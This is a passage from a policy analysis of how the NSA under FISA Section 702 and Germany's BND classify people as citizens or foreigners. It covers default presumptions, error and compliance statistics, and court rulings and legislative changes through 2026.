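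Analysts must also keep checking once messages arrive. In 2014 an automated system reminded them to review an account's messages within five business days of the first delivery and at least every 30 days after that. They read a sample to confirm that the account belonged to the intended person and to look for signs that a user was American or in the United States. Telephone calls collected from the network had no equivalent reminders. Reviewing messages is valuable because they often reveal more about people than an address does, but it means the NSA has to read someone's messages to learn that it should not have collected them.

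If the signs appear, the NSA must promptly stop collecting from the selector and from any other selector that the same person uses. It must then purge what it collected, with some exceptions. The NSA's director may decide to keep particular messages that contain significant foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, but only if the analyst had good reason to believe that the target was a foreigner abroad. If the analyst mistyped an address or skipped the checks, the NSA must purge the messages.

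The purge rule does not cover every American whose words end up in the database. When an American writes to a correctly chosen foreign target, the government calls the collection "incidental" and may keep the message under certain restrictions. It calls collection "inadvertent" only when it results from a mistake, such as targeting an American whom the analyst took for a foreigner. Both kinds expose Americans, but only inadvertent collection is a classification error.

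### What the NSA assumed when it did not know

When an NSA analyst found no evidence of a person's status, the agency applied its 2009 defaults. The leaked document that Cheney-Lippold quotes, known as Exhibit B, also lists what could reverse each default.

| What the NSA knew | Default status | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The person is in the United States | U.S. person | Positive identification as a foreigner without permanent residence, or communications that give reason to think so |
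| The person is abroad | Not a U.S. person | Positive identification as a U.S. person, or communications that give reason to think so |
| The person's location is unknown | Not a U.S. person | The same evidence as for someone abroad |

The defaults for known locations are sensible guesses about most people. The default for unknown locations is harder to defend, because not knowing where someone is gives no reason to think that the person is foreign. It reflects the NSA's judgement that treating some Americans as foreigners is a lesser mistake than giving a foreigner protections meant for Americans.

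This default alone did not make anyone a target, because Section 702 also requires a reasonable belief that the target is abroad. The Board reported that analysts had to cite evidence for that belief, so an unknown location should stop the targeting. The presumption would matter more for the other people in a target's messages. The restrictions on keeping and sharing what the NSA collects mainly protect U.S. persons, so a correspondent whom the agency presumes to be foreign loses most of that protection.

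The NSA had to handle unknown locations more cautiously when the traffic it copied from the internet's main cables came in bundles of several messages. Under rules from 2011, if the agency could not tell where the person using the connection was, it had to put the bundle in a separate store that only specially trained analysts could open. Nobody could use the bundle until someone had established that it contained no purely domestic message. The agency and the court could therefore set different defaults for unknown locations in different kinds of data.

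The rules of 2009 and 2014 may no longer be in force word for word. The court approves the procedures again with each annual certification, and the government has not published the court's order of March 2026.

### A dual national in Lyon

Suppose Claire was born in Boston, where her French parents were working, and moved to Lyon with them when she was three. She is a citizen of both the United States and France. She writes in French, uses a Gmail account and works for a company that exports machine tools. An informant tells the CIA that the company may be supplying a foreign weapons programme, and the CIA nominates Claire's address to the NSA.

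Claire connects from Lyon, has a French telephone number and writes to French colleagues. The analyst cites the connection records and correctly concludes that she is in France. Nothing in the file suggests that she is American, so the analyst has no conflicting evidence to resolve. Under the 2009 default she counts as a non-U.S. person, and the analyst records that status without giving separate reasons. The two senior reviewers find the evidence that she is in Lyon convincing and approve the request. The NSA has made an exclusion error, probably without anyone breaking a rule.

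Raising the threshold from 51 to 90 percent would hardly have helped Claire. An analyst who saw only this evidence might reasonably be 95 percent sure that she was foreign, since most people who live in Lyon and write in French are. Knowing her birthplace would have settled the matter, but the Board mentioned no particular record, such as a file of passport holders, that analysts had to search before deciding. Analysts had a general duty to be diligent, and how much they had to check depended on the case.

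Later checks of Claire's messages may reveal the mistake. If the analyst's sample includes an email about renewing her American passport, the NSA must stop collecting from the Gmail address and delete what it has collected, unless the director decides to keep particular messages. But if she never writes about being American, each monthly review will turn up more French emails from Lyon, and the analyst will become more confident that she is a foreigner.

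If the informant had mentioned that she was born in Boston, the analyst would have had to resolve the conflicting evidence before proceeding. If she flew to Boston for a wedding, the NSA would have to stop collecting while she was there, whatever passport it thought she held. The same would be true of a cousin with only French nationality who travelled with her.

The location test therefore protects some people whom a citizens-only rule would leave out. An undocumented resident of Houston, whom OpenAI's surveillance bans do not cover, cannot be an intentional target of Section 702 collection while he is in the United States. A permanent resident of Chicago who visits her mother in Mumbai is still a U.S. person under the law, but once the NSA knows she has left the country, it presumes by default that she is not.

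### Citizenship made of data

Cheney-Lippold thinks cases like these are more than mistakes. Internet users don't show birth certificates or passports, so the NSA had to judge them by their communications. Once it was 51 percent confident that a user was foreign, he argues, the user became a foreigner for the purposes of surveillance and lost a citizen's privacy. He calls this *jus algoritmi*, citizenship by algorithm, a term modeled on *jus soli* (citizenship by birthplace) and *jus sanguinis* (citizenship by descent). A person's status under it can change with each new message or contact, and users can't know or challenge their status because the process is secret.

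He lists factors from another leaked document from 2009, Exhibit A, to show what the data consisted of. They include direct contact with someone associated with a foreign power or territory, being listed in such a person's address book, and using encryption that almost no one else uses. He also cites a report in the Brazilian newspaper *O Globo* that an NSA search tool, XKeyscore, detected foreigners by the language of their emails and calls. He concludes that the ideal citizen in this system would speak only English, never leave the country and have no foreign friends.

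Parts of this argument do not fit the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's account. Cheney-Lippold admits that the exact process was unknown when he wrote, and that the judgement might come from a computer, an analyst or both. The Board described an analyst who gathers evidence and two colleagues who review the file. It mentioned no running score like the one *Citizen Ex* displays. Software may well have supplied some of the evidence, but a person made the decision.

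The factors in Exhibit A also seem mostly to concern whether a selector would yield foreign intelligence, rather than whether its user is a citizen. The Board reported that the procedures listed factors for making the intelligence decision, and that this decision required the analyst to name a "foreign power or foreign territory." Cheney-Lippold's factors use the same phrase. A woman's contact with an arms dealer is evidence of what she might know, but poor evidence of her citizenship. If the factors do belong to the intelligence decision, he has overstated how much a person's contacts could count towards classifying her as foreign.

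He also overstates the effect of data on people inside the United States. In one of his examples, someone connecting from Ann Arbor stops being a citizen after producing enough foreign-looking data. Such data might mislead an analyst about their status, but Section 702 would still forbid targeting anyone the NSA believes is in Michigan. The person would lose that protection only if the analyst also came to believe that the person was abroad.

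The purge requirement is the strongest evidence against *jus algoritmi* as a description of the law. If the NSA discovers that Claire is American, it generally has to delete her messages, including those it collected while it sincerely thought she was French. That requirement would make no sense if the analyst's belief had made her a foreigner. Cheney-Lippold anticipates this objection and replies that labelling a citizen foreign corrupts the idea of citizenship itself, so "misidentification" is the wrong word. But under the rules it is a misidentification, and someone in Claire's position has a good reason to want it treated as one, because the duty to delete her messages depends on the label having been a mistake.

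His argument is much stronger as a description of what Claire experiences. Her legal citizenship does not help her until an analyst notices it. She cannot bring a birth certificate to a hearing, as a voter wrongly removed from a list can, because she does not know that anyone has made a decision about her. The practice of inferring status from location also supports his argument. A presumption based on her whereabouts determines how she is classified, as a passport would at a border, whether or not any analyst ever wrote down 51 percent.

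### The law since June 2026

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March. The statute allows collection until that certification expires. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates the expiry date as 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

Some lawmakers doubted that this arrangement would hold. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, warned of litigation and a possible interruption. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that companies still have a legal duty to hand over data, and that people on all sides of the debate expected any challenge from them to fail. The new Director of National Intelligence, Jay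 Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter that relays a report by The Intercept. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies began to refuse to hand over data.

The lapse also affects Americans abroad. Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that all of Title VII of FISA expired, including the powers to target Americans overseas. If the NSA found out today that Claire was American, the government would probably have to use older parts of the act to get her emails. Those generally require it to show a court probable cause that she is an agent of a foreign power.

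Congress has not agreed on a replacement. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for an extension to April 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, Banner and Backbone reported. By mid-November supporters were trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. On 12 November EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress opposing this. As of 18 November the negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and an account published on 4 December gave no later decision.

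The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for those of Americans, which the FBI can now do with internal approval. A warrant rule would not change the foreignness determination, and it too would depend on knowing whether someone is a U.S. person. An FBI agent who searched the database for Claire's address would need a warrant only because she is a U.S. person, and would have to know this before applying for one.

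## How often the NSA's decisions were found wrong

When an NSA analyst mistakes an American for a foreigner, the mistake enters the government's error statistics only if someone later discovers that the person is American. The published figures also count different things. The most reassuring of them, a compliance rate above 99.8 percent, does not measure how often the NSA correctly judges whether someone is American or foreign.

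### The Justice Department's review of 2013

In 2013 the Justice Department reviewed a year of NSA targeting decisions to find out how many had been wrong from the start. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 description, the Department counted cases in which the NSA began collecting from a selector and then realised from the messages it received that a user was a U.S. person or was in the United States. These cases made up 0.4 percent of decisions, according to the passage reproduced in emptywheel's critical blog post *NSA Only Finds 59% of Its Targeting of US Persons*. The Department left out foreigners who travelled to the United States after collection had begun, because the analyst had been right about them at the time.

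The 0.4 percent combines mistakes about status with mistakes about location, and the published result does not separate them. An engineer from Detroit living in Dubai would count because he is a U.S. person, and a Syrian student who had already moved to Michigan would count because she was in the United States. Mistakes about location are probably easier to notice, since connection records can reveal them, while a person's citizenship may never come up in the messages. If so, the review missed more Americans abroad than foreigners in the United States.

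The review measured something close to precision. It found that at least 0.4 percent of the selectors the NSA accepted as foreign should have failed the test. It did not measure how often an American who comes to the NSA's attention ends up labelled foreign, which also depends on how many Americans the analysts correctly turned away. Suppose the NSA approved 100,000 selectors and 400 of them belonged to Americans. If analysts had considered 800 Americans' selectors in all, they got half of them wrong, but if they had considered 40,000, they got 1 percent wrong. The published result would be 0.4 percent in both cases.

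The blog post multiplied 0.4 percent by the 89,138 targets the government reported for 2013 and concluded that the NSA wrongly targeted 356 U.S. persons a year. An internal NSA audit had listed only 20 targeted U.S. persons and 191 "other inadvertent" cases, so the post argued that the agency's checks were missing many mistakes. That may well be true, but the calculation doesn't prove it, because some of the 356 would be foreigners in the United States, the audit may have covered different months, and 0.4 percent is a share of decisions, not of targets.

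### What the compliance rate counts

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published newer figures in April 2026. The NSA's "targeting compliance rate" was at least 99.82 percent in every six-month period from June 2021 to November 2024, and the FBI's was at least 99.96 percent. These are the staff's findings, since no quorum of the Board voted on the report. Its title page lists one member.

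According to a footnote, officials divide the number of incidents in a period that involved the targeting procedures by the average number of selectors from which the agency was collecting. The incidents include errors in starting collection, delays in stopping it, faulty documentation, late notifications and collecting too much. A rate of 99.82 percent therefore means 18 incidents for every 10,000 selectors.

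Many of these incidents did not involve mistaking an American for a foreigner. More importantly, many such mistakes do not count as incidents because, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report, an analyst who did the required checks and reached a reasonable but mistaken belief had not broken the procedures.

| What happens | Wrong about the target at the start? | Counted in the 0.4 percent? | Compliance incident? |
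|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst does the checks, targets an American and later finds out | Yes | Yes | No |
| An analyst skips the checks, targets an American and later finds out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An analyst does the checks, targets an American and never finds out | Yes | No | No |
| An analyst targets a foreigner abroad but documents the decision badly | No | No | Yes |
| A foreign target flies to Boston and the NSA promptly stops collecting | No | No | No |
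| A foreign target flies to Boston and the NSA stops too late | No | No | Yes |

An agency whose analysts always followed the rules could therefore have a perfect compliance rate while targeting many Americans, and bad paperwork could give it a poor rate even if it targeted none. The 2013 review found 40 wrong decisions per 10,000, while the later reports found at most 18 incidents of all kinds combined per 10,000 selectors. The comparison is rough because the years and denominators differ, but it suggests that most wrong decisions never count as incidents.

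The staff nevertheless wrote that the rates "demonstrate that, overwhelmingly," the agencies are not targeting U.S. persons, "even inadvertently or mistakenly." That may be true, but the compliance rates do not establish it. The 0.4 percent review is better evidence, despite its age, because it was an attempt to count mistakes about people. Since that review, the programme has grown almost fourfold, to about 349,823 targets in 2025.

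Multiplying these rates by the number of targets does not give the number of misidentified Americans either. Taking 0.18 percent of 349,823 gives about 630, but that rate is per selector, and one target may use several selectors or be a group or an organisation. The rate also covers six months while the target count covers a year, and the 630 would include cases of late paperwork. Taking 0.4 percent gives about 1,400, but the NSA chose some of the 2025 targets in earlier years and may have made several decisions about others. The staff described all 349,823 targets as non-U.S. persons abroad, so the total also includes any Americans the NSA has not recognised as such.

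### Domestic messages on the internet's cables

Upstream collection, a part of Section 702 surveillance, takes messages from the networks that carry internet traffic. There are too many for analysts to look at each one first, so the NSA relied on technical filters to keep out "wholly domestic" communications, meaning those whose sender and intended recipients are all in the United States. This definition depends on location, not citizenship, so it covers an email between two French tourists in Miami but not one from someone in Lyon to an American in Paris.

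For years the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises the programme, believed that domestic messages could get past the filters only in rare, theoretical cases. In May 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA was collecting whole internet "transactions", sets of data packets that may hold one message or several. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 concluded that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of wholly domestic messages a year.

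NSA staff manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the more than 13.25 million that the agency had collected upstream in the first half of 2011. About a tenth of the sample, 5,081 transactions, held several messages, and ten of these contained at least one wholly domestic message. If the sample was typical, the agency collected about 2,600 such transactions in those six months. Because this estimate rested on only ten cases, the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965, which the court expressed as roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

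The NSA had not examined single-message transactions in the same way. When the court asked about them, the agency gave no estimate, but said they should be no more likely to be domestic than the bundles were to contain something domestic. The court then calculated its own estimate. Ten of the 5,081 bundles, or 0.197 percent, had contained something domestic, and the same share of about 11.9 million single-message transactions is about 23,000 in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. This is an upper estimate that depends on the NSA's assurance, whereas the estimate for bundles was based on ten domestic cases that people had found.

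For a further 224 bundles, the reviewers could not establish who or where the person using the account was, even after an intensive search of the available information. The NSA proposed to presume that none of these bundles contained domestic messages. The court accepted that the number that did was probably small but refused to presume that it was zero. There were 22 unresolved bundles for every one known to contain a domestic message, so treating them all as domestic would have raised the share of bundles counted as containing domestic messages from 0.2 percent to 4.6 percent.

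The government blacked out much of the court's description of the filters, but the published parts describe two ways they failed. The first resulted from how email is routed. An email from Chicago to Denver travels in several legs, passing through one or more servers between the sender and the recipient. The data on each leg carries only the IP addresses of that leg's two ends. If one leg runs through another country, equipment on that leg may find a foreign address and no sign that both people are in the United States. The NSA would then collect the email if its text mentioned a target's address anywhere, even if neither correspondent was a target.

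The other failure was that the equipment generally could not distinguish a transaction with one message from a transaction with many. If a single message in a transaction involved a target's selector, the NSA could take the whole transaction, including unrelated messages between people in the United States.

The court still approved the rules for choosing targets, but found that the rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The statute forbids the NSA to intentionally collect a message when it knows at the time that everyone involved is in the United States. If the equipment cannot recognise a domestic message, nobody knows this at the time. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract creates a similar problem.

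The sample is the best of these measurements in one respect, because NSA staff looked for errors in a random selection instead of waiting for errors to come to light. But they were looking for domestic messages, not for Americans, and they stopped analysing a message once they had established that one party was abroad. The court estimated that the NSA collected at least 1.3 million bundles a year in which the person using the account was abroad and was not a target. The court had no way of knowing how many of these contained an American's messages. If only 1 percent did, that would be 13,000 a year.

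These numbers describe a system that has since changed. In 2017 the government stopped collecting messages that merely mention a target, and in 2024 Congress expressly prohibited the practice, according to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The single messages, up to 46,000 a year, were all of this kind.

### The unreleased ruling of March 2026

The same court issued another critical opinion on 17 March 2026, which the government has not released. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to send a letter confirming that the opinion exists and asking for its release, which congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces. Almost everything else publicly known about the opinion comes from news reports or from senators who are not allowed to disclose what they have read.

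The ruling concerns searches of messages that the agencies have already collected. Since 2024, FBI employees have needed prior approval to search for an American's messages, but this rule does not cover searches for foreigners. Suppose an employee searches for a foreign arms dealer, then filters the results to show only the dealer's correspondence with a professor in Ohio. The employee now has the professor's messages without entering a search for the professor.

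IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the court held that filtering results to show one American's messages counts as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. Wired reported that analysts had used the filters without the approvals, written justifications and records that the law requires. The Western Journal, also relying on The New York Times, reported that the ruling applies to the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The Justice Department has appealed, and no result of the appeal is public.

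The FBI had already had problems with a similar tool. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that a "participants filter" had run searches that nobody had properly counted, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați*, a Romanian summary of Wired's reporting. The FBI switched the filter off the next month and later restored it with changes that the Department had approved. The Brennan Center describes the tool that followed as different but similar.

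If the reports are right, the system failed by treating an American professor's messages as part of a search for a foreigner, so he lost a protection that depended on the form of the search. Nobody in the example mistakes him for a foreigner, and using the filter may depend on knowing exactly who he is. Correctly identifying Americans protects them only if the software connects the identification to the rule.

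Senator Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told colleagues in June that the opinion "describes serious abuses" (Wyden, 2026). He has read the opinion, but he was also campaigning against renewing Section 702 without reforms. The law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions by 13 September. On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

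### Are the errors rare, and does deletion repair them?

The government argues that its safeguards work because errors are rare and the agencies delete what they should not have collected. This is a reasonable defence for the targeting errors that the NSA discovers. One wrong decision in 250 is a low rate, and the purge rule covers honest mistakes too, although the NSA may keep some technical data to help it avoid collecting from the same person again.

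Officials make a similar case about searches for Americans. A government fact sheet published eight days after the March ruling gave the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9 percent, IBTimes UK reported. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, later told Congress that the figure was over 99 percent. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff said the FBI's earlier filter probably created little risk to privacy, because the filtered results mostly overlapped with those of the original search and employees could have found most of them anyway.

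Laperruque (2026) answers in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the agencies did not log the filtered searches as searches, so auditors could not review them and the annual totals left them out. The Brennan Center argues that for this reason the reported improvement "cannot be taken at face value." The FBI reported 7,413 searches for U.S. persons in 2025. For example, if 98.9 percent of those complied with the rules, but employees also ran 1,000 unlogged searches without approval, the true compliance rate would be about 87 percent. Nobody has published the number of filtered searches, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

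The overlap argument is also weaker than it sounds. Picking out one American's twelve emails from ten thousand is a different intrusion from being able to come across them, even though the staff may be right that a filter gives an employee no new messages. The approval rule exists to make someone justify picking out those emails.

Critics have another reason not to rely on the government's figures. In 2011 the court wrote that, with the disclosure about upstream collection, the government had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme for the third time in less than three years. According to IBTimes UK, in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general put the FBI's compliance at 98.6 percent for the year to April, but found that the office that audits the searches was understaffed, and would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the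 past."

Until somebody learns that Claire is American, the NSA keeps her emails under the ordinary time limit. Its 2011 rules set that limit at five years from the expiry of the certification that authorised the collection.

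## Germany's traffic filter and the court that extended protection to foreigners

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), copies large amounts of traffic from internet cables and satellite links and searches it for information about other countries. Until 2020 it assumed that the German constitution did not protect the privacy of foreigners' communications abroad. The constitution did protect German citizens everywhere and anyone in Germany, so the BND used an automatic filter to remove their communications. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that foreigners abroad are protected too. The BND still needs the filter because the court let it keep treating Germans and foreigners differently in several ways.

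The protected group differs slightly from the American one. FISA covers green-card holders wherever they travel, but the German filter has no equivalent category for permanent residents. A Turkish citizen who has lived in Berlin for thirty years therefore loses its protection when she visits Izmir.

### How the filter sorts traffic

After Edward Snowden's leaks, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, held an inquiry into the NSA and its cooperation with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. According to an expert statement published by the Bundestag (2021), the leaks had shown that the BND was collecting millions of metadata records a day (who contacted whom and when, but not what they said) and passing them to the NSA. Some of the collection took place at DE-CIX, a large internet exchange in Frankfurt. No law authorised it until parliament passed one at the end of 2016.

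The constitutional court described the filter, known as DAFIS, in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020). Software first sorts the traffic by type and discards whatever is useless for technical reasons. DAFIS then looks for signs that a German citizen or someone in Germany is taking part in a communication:

- It matches IP addresses to countries.
- It looks for formal markers, such as a web or email address ending in .de.
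- It compares telephone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers with the "Article 10 List", the BND's own list of identifiers that belong to Germans or people in Germany. The name refers to the article of the constitution that protects private telecommunications.

If DAFIS finds a sign of a German connection, the communication drops out of the foreign-surveillance programme, although a separate law, the Article 10 Act, lets the BND search some traffic between Germany and other countries. If DAFIS finds no sign, the communication counts as foreign by default, as people whose location was unknown did under the NSA's 2009 procedures.

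The court asked several organisations how well such a filter could work. Kurz, Engling and Rehak (2019) answered for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, in *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zum BND-Gesetz und zur Ausland-Ausland-Fernmeldeaufklärung*. They said that DAFIS also filters by content and that all its methods fail in predictable ways.

An IP address shows where a device joins the network, which may be far from the device itself. A commuter in Munich may appear to be abroad because the train's wifi operator routes all its customers through a foreign data centre. Virtual private networks have the same effect, as Kurz and colleagues note, citing a technical opinion written for the Bundestag's inquiry. Commercial databases of IP locations can also take weeks or months to update after one company sells a block of addresses to another. The BND told the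 court that it uses further markers to identify people in Germany whose traffic seems to come from abroad.

Those markers are often missing. An address ending in gmail.com doesn't show its owner's nationality, and millions of people in Germany use foreign mail providers. When one of their emails passes between two servers outside Germany, neither server's IP address will look German. The NSA's upstream filters failed for a similar reason.

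A German engineer living in Nairobi might have a Kenyan telephone number and a Gmail account. When she emails a Kenyan colleague, both IP addresses are Kenyan and neither email address ends in .de. Only the Article 10 List could protect her, and only if the BND already knows that the account belongs to a German and keeps a record of it. According to *Secret Report German Federal Intelligence Service BND Violates Laws by the Dozen*, a leaked report by Germany's data protection commissioner found that the BND had set up several databases, including one for DAFIS, without the order and consultation that the law required.

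If Anna contacts a friend in Hamburg instead, the filter has two chances to find a German. But the evidence about the friend may not be on the cable the BND has tapped, because the two directions of a video call can take different routes, one through London and the other through Frankfurt. With an encrypted messenger, the BND may see that somebody is using the service but not whom they are talking to.

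Kurz and colleagues concluded that the BND could reliably tell domestic from foreign traffic only by examining its content in depth, the intrusion the filter is supposed to prevent. They added that the filter is especially likely to misclassify investigative journalists and activists, because many of them hide where they are.

### What 99 percent accuracy means in a day

The government told the court that its system could match an IP address to a country with 98 percent certainty. This figure covers one check, which locates a device but doesn't identify its user. According to Kurz and colleagues, the German internet industry association eco estimated that DAFIS as a whole sorted between 98.5 and 99 percent of traffic correctly. The parties disputed the filter's reliability, and the court recorded that nobody knew how many communications DAFIS wrongly classed as purely foreign.

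DE-CIX carried about 500 billion connections a day in 2016. Kurz and colleagues calculated that a filter with 99 percent accuracy would sort 5 billion of them wrongly every day, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy would still sort 500 million wrongly. At eco's lower estimate of 98.5 percent, the number would be 7.5 billion.

These totals overstate the BND's actual errors, because it doesn't copy the whole exchange. Kurz and colleagues wrote that agencies typically copy individual customer lines, which carry up to 100 gigabits per second. A line running at that speed would carry about 1.4 percent of DE-CIX's peak traffic in September 2019. A connection is also much smaller than a conversation, since opening one web page may create dozens of connections.

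Suppose the BND copies 1 percent of the 500 billion connections, and a tenth of those 5 billion involve a German or someone in Germany. At 99 percent accuracy, the filter makes 50 million mistakes a day. If it is equally accurate for both groups, 5 million protected connections pass as foreign, and it discards 45 million foreign ones unnecessarily. If it never mistakes a foreigner for a German, its overall accuracy is still 99 percent, but all 50 million mistakes are exclusion errors, and a tenth of the protected connections pass as foreign. Because DAFIS treats a communication as foreign unless it finds a German sign, its mistakes probably lean towards exclusion, but nobody has published figures showing how far.

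BND staff never see most of the communications that pass the filter. The BND keeps the content of a communication only if it matches a search term, usually an email address or telephone number, and staff then check the matches by hand. The court reported that an average of 260 transmissions a day reached the relevant departments. Metadata has much less protection, because the BND stores all metadata that passes the filter, without using search terms. Kurz and colleagues gave the storage period as six months. If the filter misclassified 5 million connections a day and each produced one record, the BND would be holding about 900 million records it should have deleted.

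### The judgment of May 2020

Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals, some of them journalists, challenged the 2016 law. Their main argument was that the privacy of telecommunications is a human right and protects foreigners as well as Germans. Humanistische Union's *Wer kontrolliert wen* recounts that three constitutional lawyers had made this argument to the Bundestag's inquiry in May 2014. One of the three, Matthias Bäcker, later represented the complainants.

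The court agreed. The German constitution binds all state authority to fundamental rights, and the court found nothing in its text or history that limits that duty to German territory. The constitution reserves some rights for Germans, but the privacy of telecommunications is not one of them. The court also saw no conflict with the sovereignty of other countries, because the ruling restrains only German authorities. And it thought that if rights stopped at the border, they would not keep up with what technology lets the state do abroad.

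The 2016 law was therefore formally invalid. A German law that restricts a fundamental right must name the right, and parliament had not done so because it believed no right was affected. The court also found the law's substance defective, but gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace it.

The court allowed bulk surveillance of foreigners but required parliament to define its purposes and limit the amount of traffic and the regions covered. Parliament also had to protect journalists' sources and intimate conversations, restrict the sharing of results, and create independent oversight with the power to make binding decisions.

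The court held that bulk surveillance of communications between people who are all German or in Germany is unconstitutional from the outset, so the law must require the BND to remove these communications. As far as technically possible, automatic filters must do this before any employee sees the data, and the BND must keep improving the filters. If a protected communication gets through anyway, staff must delete it as soon as they recognise it, unless it reveals an immediate danger, for example to someone's life. The court called the old law's simple ban on collecting Germans' data "misleading", because it suggested that the BND could avoid such collection entirely.

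One complainant was a German citizen, whom the law was already supposed to protect. The court reasoned that copying a German's data does not infringe his rights if the filter, DAFIS, then deletes it without a trace. He was entitled to complain only because DAFIS could not catch everything and BND staff would read some of what it missed.

### Whom the BND still has to recognise

The table shows how the position of three people differs under the court's ruling. It covers only the BND's powers of foreign surveillance.

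| | German citizen abroad | Foreigner in Germany | Foreigner abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a constitutional right to private telecommunications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BND may target the person without specific grounds | No | No | Yes, for purposes defined by law |
| BND recognises a communication that the filter missed | Must delete it, except in immediate danger | Must delete it, except in immediate danger | May keep and analyse it within legal limits |
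| BND must notify the person of unlawful collection | In some cases | In some cases | No |

The BND therefore has to know people's nationality to avoid targeting Germans abroad, and their location to protect everyone in Germany. It may also have to distinguish citizens of other European Union countries from other foreigners. The 2016 law allowed search terms aimed at these EU citizens only under extra conditions, so an analyst had to know whether a man in São Paulo was Brazilian or Portuguese. The court declined to decide whether Germany may treat other EU citizens less favourably than its own, because the answer depends partly on unresolved questions of EU law.

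The court extended only part of the protection to foreigners, so the sorting is still necessary. The main change is that a mistake does less harm. Before 2020, if DAFIS mistook Anna for a Kenyan, the BND handled her emails under rules written for people who supposedly had no constitutional rights. Now it has to give her at least the protections it owes a Kenyan, including independent oversight and limits on the purposes of surveillance and on data sharing. She still loses the ban on targeting her and the right to have her messages deleted, but she keeps some protection even if nobody notices the mistake. An American whom the NSA mistakes for a foreigner has less protection, because so many of the American rules depend on being a U.S. person.

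### The laws of 2021 and 2026

The German government published a draft of the replacement law on 25 November 2020, and the industry's reply, eco's *Stellungnahme zum RefE eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2020), is dated eight days later. Parliament passed the law in 2021, and it took effect at the start of 2022. It prohibits collecting the personal data of Germans and people in Germany, requires automatic filters as far as technically possible, and orders the BND to delete any such data the filters miss, with exceptions for serious dangers. It also created the Independent Control Council, whose members include former judges, to check whether surveillance is legal.

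In October 2024, the court found one of the Article 10 Act's powers to search traffic between Germany and other countries unconstitutional. It let the BND keep using that power until the end of 2026 at the latest, but only if automatic filters remove and delete purely domestic traffic "as far as technically possible" (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024). Neither this condition nor the 2021 law sets a maximum error rate. If the best available filter is 98 percent accurate, the BND can comply with the law while wrongly keeping millions of protected connections.

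The Bundestag passed a much larger reform on 13 November 2026 by 309 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to dpa-AFX's *Geheimdienste erhalten mehr Befugnisse im Inland und Ausland* (2026). The bill then went to the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states and has until 18 December to respond. The law is due to take effect on 31 December, Pressecop24's *Nachrichtendienst-Reform* (2026) reported. It allows the BND to store content from foreign surveillance for up to six months and metadata for up to 13, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI auswerten und Wohnungen betreten*. Metadata that the filter wrongly passes as foreign could therefore stay in the BND's files for more than twice as long as under the 2016 law.

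Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior ministry official, assessed the government's draft for a civil-rights organisation in July. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, doubted that the constitution allows the draft's proposals to let the BND pass unfiltered raw data to the German army and foreign services, or to give it wider access to domestic communications. If the BND passed on unfiltered data, Germans whose messages were in it would depend on the recipient to recognise them as German. The Bundestag amended the bill before passing it, so some of his criticisms may no longer apply.

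He also dismissed the draft's tighter cap on surveillance, 15 percent instead of 30, because the percentage applies to the networks' capacity and not to the traffic they carry. If networks used only a fifth of their capacity on average, the BND could still copy three quarters of the traffic under the 15 percent cap.

### The argument for treating Germans differently

The government first defended the distinction by arguing that the constitution's fundamental rights did not bind the BND when it monitored foreigners abroad. The court flatly rejected that view, as an expert told the Bundestag during the debate on the 2021 law. In 2026 the government argued from need. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said that Germany was a constant target of hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as hacking, sabotage and disinformation, and had relied too often on its partners for security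 (Bundestag, 2026). This is a reason to collect foreign intelligence, but it does not explain why a German in Nairobi should have more protection than her Kenyan neighbour.

The court gave a better explanation, which is that surveillance generally harms Germans more because German authorities can do more to them afterwards. A German abroad is still subject to German jurisdiction, needs German officials for her identity papers and will probably return to Germany more often than a foreigner would visit. German authorities usually cannot arrest a Kenyan in Nairobi or search his house, whatever the BND has learned about him.

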